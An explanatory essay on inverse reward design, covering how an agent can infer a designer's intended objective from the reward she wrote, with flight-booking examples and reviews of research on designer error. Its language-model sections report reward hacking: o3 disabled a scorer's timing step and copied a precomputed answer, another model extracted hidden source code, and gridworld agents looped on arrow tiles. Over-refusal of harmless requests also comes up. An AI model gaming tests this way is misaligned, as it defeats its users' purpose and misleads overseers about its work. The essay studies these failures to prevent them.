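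The choice is even harder when the designer is working on someone else's behalf. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a simulated domain expert, who expressed preferences by ranking 12 videos of the hungry and thirsty creature. Given only the rewards and the ranking, participants were right 65 per cent of the time about which reward produced better policies, and just over half of them did no better than chance.

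In a second condition, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs compared.

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With it, the success rate rose to 93 per cent, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95 per cent. The score alone increased the odds of choosing the better reward from about 1.9:1 to about 13:1. If the pairs were equally difficult, that corresponds to a fourfold increase in β, so a designer's β depends partly on her tools. The study was small, its expert was perfectly consistent, and participants did not have to write a reward from scratch.

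The score is also useful for checking an existing reward, but it depends on which outcomes the person ranks. A ranks the two flights in Alice's design context in the same order as her real objective, B, so it scores 1. Across all four flights in the example, A and B agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so the score falls to 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including different kinds of runs. In their grid, 12 well-chosen runs gave nearly the same result as 1,200.

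A designer can also check behaviour carefully and still miss what matters because her measurement is poor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates this with automated designers, which are language models that write a reward, train a policy and revise the reward. (The paper also abbreviates this process as IRD, but it involves no inference about the designer.) On ten robot-arm tasks, five rounds of revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. The distance from the benchmark's reward fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. That alone would not be a problem for an agent that infers objectives from behaviour and ignores the weights.

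Some high-scoring behaviour was also undesirable. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The care tasks were hard to judge from video because success depends on forces that are hard to see. Ratings of whether the robot had completed its task had a correlation of only 0.36 with benchmark scores for these tasks, compared with 0.78 for the robot arm. The only raters were two of the researchers, but the examples still show that if a designer selects rewards by a score, her choices are evidence about the score, and the agent may infer an objective that leaves out the patient's pain.

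A team can estimate β by giving designers tasks with a known objective and recording the rewards they write. Until then, the agent can average over several values of β. If it assigns equal probability to β = 2 and β = 0 in the original flight example, the probability of C is 0.21, compared with 0.10 if it is sure that β is 2.

### The agent she designed for

IRD predicts the behaviour that each possible reward would have produced. Booth and colleagues show how much this prediction can depend on the learning algorithm. They trained agents on each of 5,196 rewards for the hungry and thirsty creature, using the same algorithm with different settings. For each setting, they ranked the rewards by how many steps the creature spent without hunger during training. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04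 and 0.12 for rankings from different discount factors, and 0.11 for rankings from two learning rates.

Over 1,000 further trials, one reward averaged roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps without hunger in total when the discount factor was 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8. With 107 rewards written by the study's participants, the rankings under four algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. These scores cover the whole training period, so a reward can rank low because agents learn slowly from it, even if it describes the task correctly. But a designer who watches an agent during training sees the same mixture of learning speed and final behaviour. The experiments also used only one kind of task.

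Participants often rejected rewards that would have done better under another algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy arrangements, 15 had rejected a reward that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings in this test, so some of the final choices may have been sensible for the agent the participant was training.

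In the flight example, suppose the test version of the booking program had a fault that hid every flight with a stop. Any reward Alice wrote would have booked the $7 nonstop flight, so her choice of A is no evidence against C. An agent unaware of the fault would still lower C's probability from 0.33 to 0.18. The agent can avoid this error by rerunning the program the designer tested, with the same settings and training time, instead of substituting an ideal planner. If that takes too much computation, it can use saved records of the test runs, at least for the rewards she tried.

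Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong. For a noisily rational demonstrator, a wrong β does no lasting harm, but a wrong discount factor or world model can make the inferred reward wrong. The discount factor result applies to IRD only by analogy, because in IRD the error concerns the agent the designer had in mind rather than her own planning. The β result applies directly if the weights can be any size, because an agent that assumes half the true β will, with enough evidence, infer weights twice as large, which rank every flight in the same order.

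Fixing the price weight at −1 removes this protection. Suppose Alice's objective is B and her real β is 0.5, but the agent assumes it is 1. If the agent repeatedly asks her to choose between the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime flight, she picks the daytime flight 62 per cent of the time, and the agent concludes that she would pay $2.50 to avoid flying at night. It would then book an overnight flight that saved $2.70, although she would rather pay the extra $2.70 to fly during the day. Asking about several price differences would expose the error, because her answers would change more gradually with price than the agent expects.

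### Missing objectives and missing options

When no candidate matches the intended objective, the posterior probabilities still add up to 1, and a wrong candidate can get a very high probability. Suppose Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying at night before a working day, but doesn't mind night flights at weekends. The agent asks the night-flight question ten times, five times for each kind of trip, and her answers always match these preferences. With β = 1, the agent assigns B a probability of 0.94 and treats her weekend answers as mistakes.

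The total number of daytime answers would not raise suspicion, since five or fewer out of ten would occur about one time in ten if B were right. But all five daytime answers came before working days, and the chance of that arrangement would be 1 in 252 if the kind of trip made no difference. The agent should therefore look for patterns in the answers it has attributed to error, using information that its objectives leave out. A broader set of candidates, with a separate weight for nights before work, would fix this case, but it would also need more evidence, since some of its weights will have no effect in the cases Alice has seen.

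Assumptions about which rewards the designer could have written can be wrong too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied agents that misjudge the options a person had when she gave feedback. They found that some errors made no difference on average, while others led the agent to believe the opposite of what it should. This applies directly to IRD, because the possible rewards are the designer's options.

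For example, suppose an early version of the booking program offered Alice only two preset rewards. One booked a $6 overnight nonstop flight and the other a $6 daytime flight with a stop. Her objective is B, so she chose the overnight flight, which scores −9 against −11 for the daytime flight. If the agent knows that she had only these two options, the odds of A over B are 1.1 to 1, and it has learned almost nothing about whether she minds night flights. If it wrongly assumes that a third preset would have booked the $7 daytime nonstop flight, the odds become 6.2 to 1. The agent then believes that she doesn't mind flying at night, although she chose the overnight flight only because her other option was worse. Recording which options appeared on her screen prevents this error. If there is no record, the agent can calculate the posterior for several plausible lists of options and act on a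 conclusion only if it holds for all of them.

### Errors that repeat

Systematic errors can become more damaging as evidence accumulates, even though random errors matter less. The most common systematic error in the study by Booth and colleagues was short-sightedness. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent chose reward values by judging how good each state was in itself. One judged that the creature was best off with neither hunger nor thirst (1), next best when only hungry (0.3), then when only thirsty (−0.35), and worst off with both (−1). But the agent adds up rewards over 200 steps, and the optimal policy under these values was to keep drinking for ever. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned something like this accumulation.

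Inverse reward design (IRD) would interpret that reward by the behaviour it produces, so it would favour objectives under which endless drinking is good. The reward's numbers are a better guide here to what the participant meant, because they at least rank the well-fed, well-watered state highest. An agent could allow for this by adding a second model of the designer, in which she ranks states one at a time, and using the evidence to help decide between the two models. Booth and colleagues suggest building on IRD in roughly this way, but they didn't test such a method.

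An agent can become confident in the wrong objective if it treats each copy of a reward as new evidence. Suppose Alice's objective is B, but she pastes A into the program for five new trips without looking at the bookings. Each trip offers the $6 overnight flight and the $8 daytime flight. If the agent treats these as five separate decisions, each one multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.2, and together they bring the odds to 53 to 1. If it had allowed a 10 per cent chance that she was copying the same reward throughout, the odds would be 1.2 to 1.

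Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, specially constructed biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also give conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Their theorems cover learning from behaviour such as demonstrations, so the second result applies to IRD only by analogy until someone shows that the IRD likelihood meets its conditions. The copying example suggests caution, since a 10 per cent change in the model of Alice changed the odds by a factor of more than 40.

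An agent can misunderstand what a person is comparing even when she makes no error. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers people who compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot loses a point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose between them at random.

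Their alternative compares regret, which for predictable movements is

value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end),

where the value of a position is the best total reward still available from it. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues prove that if people do choose in this way, unlimited comparisons are enough to find a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas the usual model gives no such guarantee in three situations they describe. In their grid world, the regret model also predicted real people's preferences better.

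The two models make identical predictions when Alice is shown two complete bookings for the same trip, so the choice between them matters directly only when an IRD agent asks about fragments of behaviour, such as a few seconds of Rob's route. The result applies only by analogy to rewards that designers write themselves, but it is still useful because it shows that the assumed model of the person can determine whether any amount of evidence will be enough.

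### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't infer both what Alice wants and how she makes mistakes from her behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy regardless of the reward.

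If Alice always books daytime flights, she may dislike night flights and choose well. Or she may love night flights and reliably choose what is worst for her, or care about nothing and book daytime flights out of habit. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does next. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour that somebody has to interpret.

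An agent that can't rule out any reward function can't protect itself against a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret. With two flights, each worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2, and an agent that chooses by coin toss can still have an expected regret of 1.

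A preference for simple explanations probably does not help here, although it does in much of science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a description of Alice's behaviour, a very short addition produces the explanation in which she wants nothing. A realistic account of her biases would probably be longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds little code, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument depends on which programming language measures the length, so its central claims are only semi-formal, but it is hard to see why a natural choice of language would favour the realistic account.

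The sign reversal also applies to IRD, because changing the signs of both β and the weights leaves every probability in the IRD likelihood unchanged. A designer with the weights (−1, −5, −3) and β = 1 is therefore as likely to write any given reward as a designer with the weights (1, 5, 3) and β = −1, who enjoys high fares and tends to choose against her own interests. IRD rules out the second designer by requiring β to be positive, and the flight example also fixes the price weight at −1. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish.

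Their main reply to their own argument is that people routinely manage to assess one another. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must share some normative assumptions, and an agent could use those too. Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd cases. For example, few people would object to assuming that Alice prefers lower fares, other things being equal. But the agent can't infer from this whether she omitted night flights on purpose, so it still needs separate evidence about specific biases.

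Learned models of bias can supply some of the information needed about the designer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. They also cite a method that learns the planner, either by assuming that people are close to noisily rational or by training on examples where the reward is known. The study by Booth and colleagues contains such examples, because participants knew the true goal when they wrote their rewards. A company could collect the same kind of data from its own designers, though their biases in a one-hour grid-world exercise may differ from their biases over months of work on a real product.

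Broader priors help only up to a point. Giving some probability to copying and short-sightedness protects the agent from overconfidence about Alice. But if the agent also considered every possible designer exactly as likely as one who makes the same choices while wanting the opposite, it would find each objective and its opposite equally likely, and no evidence from Alice would change that.

### Tests to run before trusting a posterior

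A team can run most of these tests before the agent acts on its conclusions:

1. **Compare the prior with the posterior.** If the ratio between the probabilities of two objectives hasn't changed, any confidence in one over the other comes from the prior.
2. **Remove one case at a time.** If dropping a single test case from the design context changes the planned action, someone should confirm that the designer really looked at that case.
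3. **Change the model of the designer.** Recalculate the posterior with several values of β, different lists of possible rewards, and some chance of copying or short-sightedness. An action that is best under only one version needs a further question first.
4. **Replay her agent.** Run the written reward with the designer's own software and settings, and check that the predicted behaviour matches what she saw. A mismatch means that the likelihoods are wrong as well.
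5. **Recover a known objective.** Simulate designers with known objectives and make some of them biased in ways the inference does not expect. Then ask real designers to write rewards for a stated goal. The true objective should seldom receive a very low probability.
6. **Try obvious comparisons.** The driving review by Knox and colleagues needed only a crash and a parked car to find serious faults. Objectives with high posterior probability should rank such pairs correctly and imply an acceptable level of risk. The team should also look for outcomes that no feature measures, and for outcomes that two features count twice.
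7. **Predict new answers.** Keep some of the designer's choices out of the inference and see how often the agent predicts them. If it is right much less often than its stated probabilities imply, look for what the failures have in common.

The first four tests need nothing new from the designer except a good record of her work. The last three take some of her time, but only they can reveal a mistake shared by every model the team has included.

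## Applying the method to language models

Suppose Alice replaces her booking planner with a language model that writes its own booking software. Her specified reward was a list of three weights. It might now be tests that the software must pass, a second language model that grades the software, a learned reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer, or a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics as checklists whose scores guide a language model's training. None of the experiments described below computes an IRD posterior for a language model, so this section assembles the application from published parts.

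All of these rewards can give the same score to work of very different quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument. One task in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on supplied evidence that can't support such an estimate. Under a model-generated rubric, an answer of zero scored higher than an answer that was faithful to the evidence. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to pad their answers to satisfy criteria for completeness.

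### The design context

A test suite's design context is the set of attempts its author ran through it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests its programming tasks on people and language-model agents, partly to make the tasks harder to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that asked OpenAI's o3 model to write fast code for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. If nobody had tried this during testing, the high score is no evidence that METR wanted this behavior, just as Alice's missing lava penalty was no evidence that she approved of lava.

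Nobody sets the weights of a learned reward model by hand, so the closest equivalent to a design context is the set of answers that people compared. An agent could learn from those comparisons directly, without IRD. IRD fits better when a team trains language models on several reward models, reads samples of the results and keeps the reward model it likes best. The list of possible rewards is then short, although each one requires a training run.

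The design context for a rubric may contain no behaviour. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for having a language model turn a user's prompt into weighted criteria. A judge later marks each answer yes, part or no on every criterion. If the model works from the prompt alone, it writes the criteria without seeing any of the answers they will reward.

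The template also includes an instruction to mostly avoid criteria that every candidate answer would quickly meet, since these can't help tell the answers apart. This instruction makes omissions from a rubric hard to interpret. If all the itineraries on offer were daytime flights, a rubric that followed the template might leave out night travel even if Alice strongly disliked it.

### Candidate objectives without a list of features

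Open-ended work has no obvious equivalent of features like price, stops and overnight travel. One could instead write a list of descriptions of what Alice might want and use a language model to estimate how well each behaviour satisfies each description. Those estimates would be another proxy with its own errors, and the method still couldn't recover an objective missing from the list.

Suppose Alice asks for a booking program and supplies 20 test trips with the correct booking for each. Consider two objectives:

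- **W:** the program books correctly on any trip.
- **T:** the program books correctly on the 20 test trips, and nothing else matters.

She tried her tests on a few ordinary programs, each either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. W and T therefore agree on the value of every program in the design context, so their likelihoods are equal and the odds between them remain the prior odds.

A language model has an advantage over Rob, who did not know what lava was. Its training text contains much about why people write tests, so it could reasonably start with a probability of 0.95 for W. METR draws a similar contrast with the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played. So for many everyday tasks, inferring the intention may be the easier part of the problem.

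### Acting cautiously

Suppose the language model can either write a general program, which has some chance p of working, or hard-code the 20 correct bookings. The hard-coded program passes every test but is useless on any other trip.

| | Value under W | Value under T | Average, if W has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General program | p | p | p |
| Hard-coded bookings | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

An agent that averages over W and T writes the general program unless the program's chance of working is below 5 per cent. If the agent gave W and T even odds, it would hard-code whenever that chance was below 50 per cent, so a weak prior does the most damage on hard tasks. Under the worst-case rule, the agent writes the general program whenever it has any chance of working. The agent could also hand in an unfinished program and admit that it doesn't work. Alice would then know not to rely on it,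 and if that is worth even 0.2 to her under W, this option averages 0.19 and beats hard-coding. The agent could also ask Alice whether hard-coding is acceptable, which would take her a few seconds to answer.

Other forms of caution, such as the penalties described earlier for departing from a base policy, need no list of objectives. Caution can also make a language model useless. If refusing a request scores zero under every candidate objective, a worst-case agent will refuse whenever even one candidate rates the answer as harmful. The robot that stays where it started has the same problem, which again depends on the reference point.

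### Inferring an intention and acting on it

The language model could compute the posterior as part of its reasoning, or a separate system could compute it and use the result to train the model or to choose among its outputs. The difference matters because in the original method the planner maximises the worst case over the posterior, so a change in the posterior can change the action directly. A language model trained on a specified reward has no such built-in connection, so it may describe Alice's intention correctly and still hard-code the bookings.

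METR found behaviour of this kind in o3. After o3 had produced one plan to exploit a scorer, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no all 10 times. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits did fit the intention, so it sometimes failed to infer what the user intended. Because the question came after the plan, the "no" answers show that o3 could make the inference when asked, but not that it had done so while planning.

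Stating the intention more clearly hardly helped when METR varied the instructions for one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. The model still planned to exploit the scorer in most runs when told to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR concedes that the model could probably recognise this scenario as contrived, and also suggests that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

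How often o3 exploited the scorer depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on the HCAST task set and in every run on one task in the RE-Bench set. Overall, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for the two sets.

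A year later, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

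| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure corresponds to W, and counting it as success corresponds to T. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It did not report asking GPT-5.6 Sol whether it recognised the intended objective, so this evaluation adds evidence about exploiting scorers but not about the gap between inferring an objective and acting on it. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

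Neither METR study used IRD, but the o3 results suggest that putting an inferred objective into the prompt may not be enough, and that the objective should affect the training reward or the selection of outputs. One approach is to penalise exploits that a second model detects. METR warns that this also rewards exploits the second model can't detect, and suggests using detected exploits to repair the scoring function instead. In IRD terms, each repair changes the specified reward and adds another case to the design context.

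### Gridworlds with language-model agents

The gap between the two rewards is easier to measure in an environment where the experimenter knows both. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In five of them, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, for example, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the goal is to complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut without an observed penalty when nobody is watching, but the hidden reward still penalizes the shortcut.

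The researchers first tested four large models without training them on the environments. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but described neither the goal nor the reward. In a second experiment, they trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. The training algorithm sampled several attempts from the same starting point and reinforced the ones that scored well relative to the others.

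| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | −62.5 | −62.5 | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | about 40 | about 25 | about 22 | near 0 |

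Çağatan and Zhao interpret the results without training as specification gaming. GPT-5-mini, for instance, repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile in Boat Race. But its hidden reward there was higher than its observed reward, and a model that has seen neither the reward nor the goal can't be choosing one over the other. The researchers partly addressed this lack of information by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version earned without the instruction, so ambiguity explained much but not all of the failure.

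Good behaviour was also weak evidence that a model had understood what the designer intended. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.3. Its written reasoning showed that it walked into the shutdown tile because it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

The training results are more relevant to IRD because the reward directly shaped the models' behaviour. The untrained Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom on both rewards, and a large gap between the two opened during training. The models found the arrow-tile loop immediately and never sampled a complete lap, so the algorithm had no better behaviour to reinforce. The researchers tried finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied outputs, but none of these fixed the problem.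 The 14-billion-parameter runs in the table had not fully converged when the researchers stopped them, so their final rewards are uncertain.

Çağatan and Zhao cite IRD but don't use it, and none of their attempted fixes changed what the reward measured. An IRD agent in Boat Race might consider both "cross arrow tiles" and "complete laps" as candidate objectives. Planning for the worst case would remove the loop's advantage, because the loop is worthless if the objective is to complete laps. But a model that never tries a lap would still not learn to complete one, so it would need better exploration as well as a better reward.

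### The reward a trained model appears to pursue

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer a different objective. They start with two versions of a language model, before and after training on a learned reward model, and look for a reward that would explain the change in its answers. They assume that training makes an answer more likely in proportion to exp(its reward), which gives

R(answer) = log(probability after training / probability before training) + c.

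The constant c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose a booking assistant originally sends a short confirmation 80 per cent of the time and a long one 20 per cent of the time, and training reverses these figures. The inferred reward is then log 4 − log ¼ ≈ 2.77 higher for the long confirmation than for the short one. The scale of this difference depends on how strongly training penalised departures from the original model.

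Beigi and colleagues assume that they can sample answers but not look up their probabilities, so they train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set with four answers from the original model. All five answers respond to the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels, unlike Z(w) in IRD. A second network splits the inferred reward into contributions from interpretable features, such as repetition or unnecessary caveats. Given 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, the method flags features that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward of those examples.

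Beigi and colleagues tested the inference by comparing the inferred reward with the known reward model used in training. Across five reward models, the rank correlations in the paper's table ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the introduction gives the minimum as 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise comparisons. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons against the original trained models, where 50 per cent would mean the judge had no overall preference.

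The flagged features also helped detect hacked answers and correct the model's behaviour. Given one hacked and one ordinary answer, they ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 79 per cent for the specified reward or simple rules such as answer length. Penalising the features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent in one test, while correct refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. A poor reference point could also make a model refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution, but here the caution came from training.

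The reconstruction test used the specified reward as its "ground truth", not what people wanted. If that reward scores long answers too highly, a perfect reconstruction will too. IRD uses the specified reward to infer what the designer intended, while IR³ uses a trained model's behaviour to infer what the training instilled. Information about the intention enters IR³ only when people label the hacked examples, so those people must already know what kind of failure to look for.

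IR³ doesn't use IRD, but a designer could use them together. If she found through IR³ that her model behaves as if long confirmations were valuable, she could add that case to the design context and say whether she agrees that they are.

### Rewards written by language models

In the cases so far, a person decided what to reward, even if a network did the scoring. In *RDA*'s formulation, a person supplies an instruction and a system writes the reward function. That system can't simply take Alice's place in IRD, because IRD's likelihood assumes that the designer tends to choose rewards that lead to behaviour she wants. This assumption is hard to justify if the system never ran an agent.

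If a language model writes a reward from Alice's instruction alone, the reward contains no evidence about her beyond the instruction. The model may add general knowledge about travellers, but that knowledge belongs in the prior. If the model writes several rewards from the same instruction, an agent that counts each one as a separate choice by Alice will become overconfident, as it did when she pasted the same reward into five trips.

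Checking the behaviour that a reward produces provides some of the missing justification. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat generated rewards as hypotheses. At several points during training, they copy the current policy, train each copy briefly under a different reward, and score all the copies with the same measure of success. Because the copies start from the same policy, a lucky start can't explain differences between their results. *RHYVE* cites IRD as related research but doesn't infer anybody's objective.

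Their main finding is that these comparisons are unreliable while the policy is still weak. In a simulated robot-arm task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent credit for progress, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the actual task. With three handcrafted rewards, starting with the frequent-credit reward and then switching to the one closer to the task raised the average peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. Giving the single-reward method the extra training that the comparisons would have used raised its peak to 0.339, but its final score was still low, at 0.019.

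The results for generated rewards were more mixed. The same switch raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set of rewards, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. For that second set, one table lists the score of the schedule chosen in advance as 0.298 and another lists it as 0.125, so the size of any benefit is unclear. In a second robot task, every method failed and the comparisons couldn't rank the rewards.

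For IRD, the record of the design context should therefore include how capable the agent was when the generator or its user compared the rewards. A reward preferred in an early comparison may have been useful only as a training aid, like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The success measure also matters, because an automated check against it provides evidence about the measure, and about what Alice wants only to the extent that she chose the measure well.

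Alice could instead look at the bookings herself. Suppose the generator shows her the flights that objectives A and C would produce in the original design context, and she picks A's. With β = 1, her choice favours objective A over C by about 3.7 to 1. She is answering a query of the kind that Mindermann and colleagues proposed, except that a language model wrote the options. The agent can interpret her choice correctly only if it has a record of the options she saw.

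## Combining rewards that conflict

Two sources of information about one person's objective can contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language will infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices will infer that she prefers cake, both confidently. At least one of these methods rests on a bad assumption. Perhaps she asked for toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to cake in weak moments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open which assumption is wrong and want the agent to become less certain when its sources conflict. The usual way of combining evidence can leave it just as sure as before.

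### Why multiplying likelihoods fails

When Alice wrote separate rewards for separate environments, the agent multiplied their likelihoods. This is correct if each likelihood describes how its evidence arose and the errors are independent. Suppose instead that Alice tells the booking agent she would pay $10 to avoid a night flight, while her past bookings suggest she would pay nothing. The agent treats each figure as her true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1. With a flat prior, multiplying the likelihoods gives a posterior centred on $5 with a standard deviation of $0.71.

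Yet $5 fits both figures very poorly, since each likelihood at that point is about four millionths of its peak. Every other value fits the pair even worse, so after the agent normalises, $5 looks like a precise estimate, and the agent is exactly as confident in it as if both figures had been $5.

Bayes' rule can represent the conflict fairly if the agent's model allows for unreliable sources. An agent that gave each figure a 10 per cent chance of being worthless would put nearly half its probability near $0 and nearly half near $10. But someone has to anticipate how a source might fail, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues think a perfect model of human biases is very hard to get.

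Statisticians face the same problem when they join several models, each with its own data. In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) explain that a fault in one model can contaminate the estimates in the others, so practitioners sometimes cut the suspect model off from the ones they trust. For example, drug researchers usually understand what the body does to a drug better than what the drug does to the body, so some fit their model of what the body does using only its own data. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) shows that cutting improves accuracy when the suspect model is grossly wrong but is of limited use when it is only slightly wrong.

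To use this approach, the agent has to know which source to distrust. Jacob and colleagues propose comparing how well the joint and separate versions predict data. That won't settle Alice's case, because if the data are her future snacks, the record of her past snacks will probably predict them best, regardless of what she really wants.

Additional sources of feedback can help. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) still multiplies likelihoods, but it combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. The paper tests this in two grid worlds by corrupting one kind of feedback without adjusting the model to account for it. Policies kept at least 90 per cent of their performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, but only 38 to 50 per cent when the demonstrations were. Each grid world had one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and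 256 stop signals, so an overtrusted source can do a lot of damage even when it supplies little of the feedback. All the feedback was simulated, and the faults were mostly extra noise rather than a consistent bias, such as a wish to impress friends. An agent with only a request for toast and a history of cake also has no other sources to outweigh the bad one.

### Four desirable properties

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two reward functions, which may be written or learned, and look for a distribution over the true reward function. The agent must act before it knows the true reward but can learn more later, so the distribution should help it choose good questions and avoid destroying options it may need. The researchers list four desirable properties, or desiderata, for this distribution. Suppose the inputs are A, with weights (−1, −5, 0) on price, stops and overnight travel, and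 D, with weights (−1, 0, −3).

1. Every combination of the inputs' individual weights should have some probability. Here that adds B, which has both penalties, and C, which has neither. If each weight has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, then where the two inputs differ, one of them is right about 95 per cent of the time.
2. Every trade-off between those of the two inputs should have some probability.
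3. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. The strong version applies to each feature separately, so if both inputs lead to nonstop bookings, every reward in the distribution should as well. The medium version applies only when all the feature counts match. The weak version applies only when every combination in the first property also leads to the same behaviour.
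4. The behaviours that the two inputs produce should be about equally common in the distribution.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the second property with flights that cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. The shortest flight is best under one input reward, which values an hour at $9, and the cheapest is best under the other, which values an hour at 11 cents. The $2 and $6 flights are best for people who value an hour at between 25 cents and $3, so the agent should consider those flights too and ask Alice before booking.

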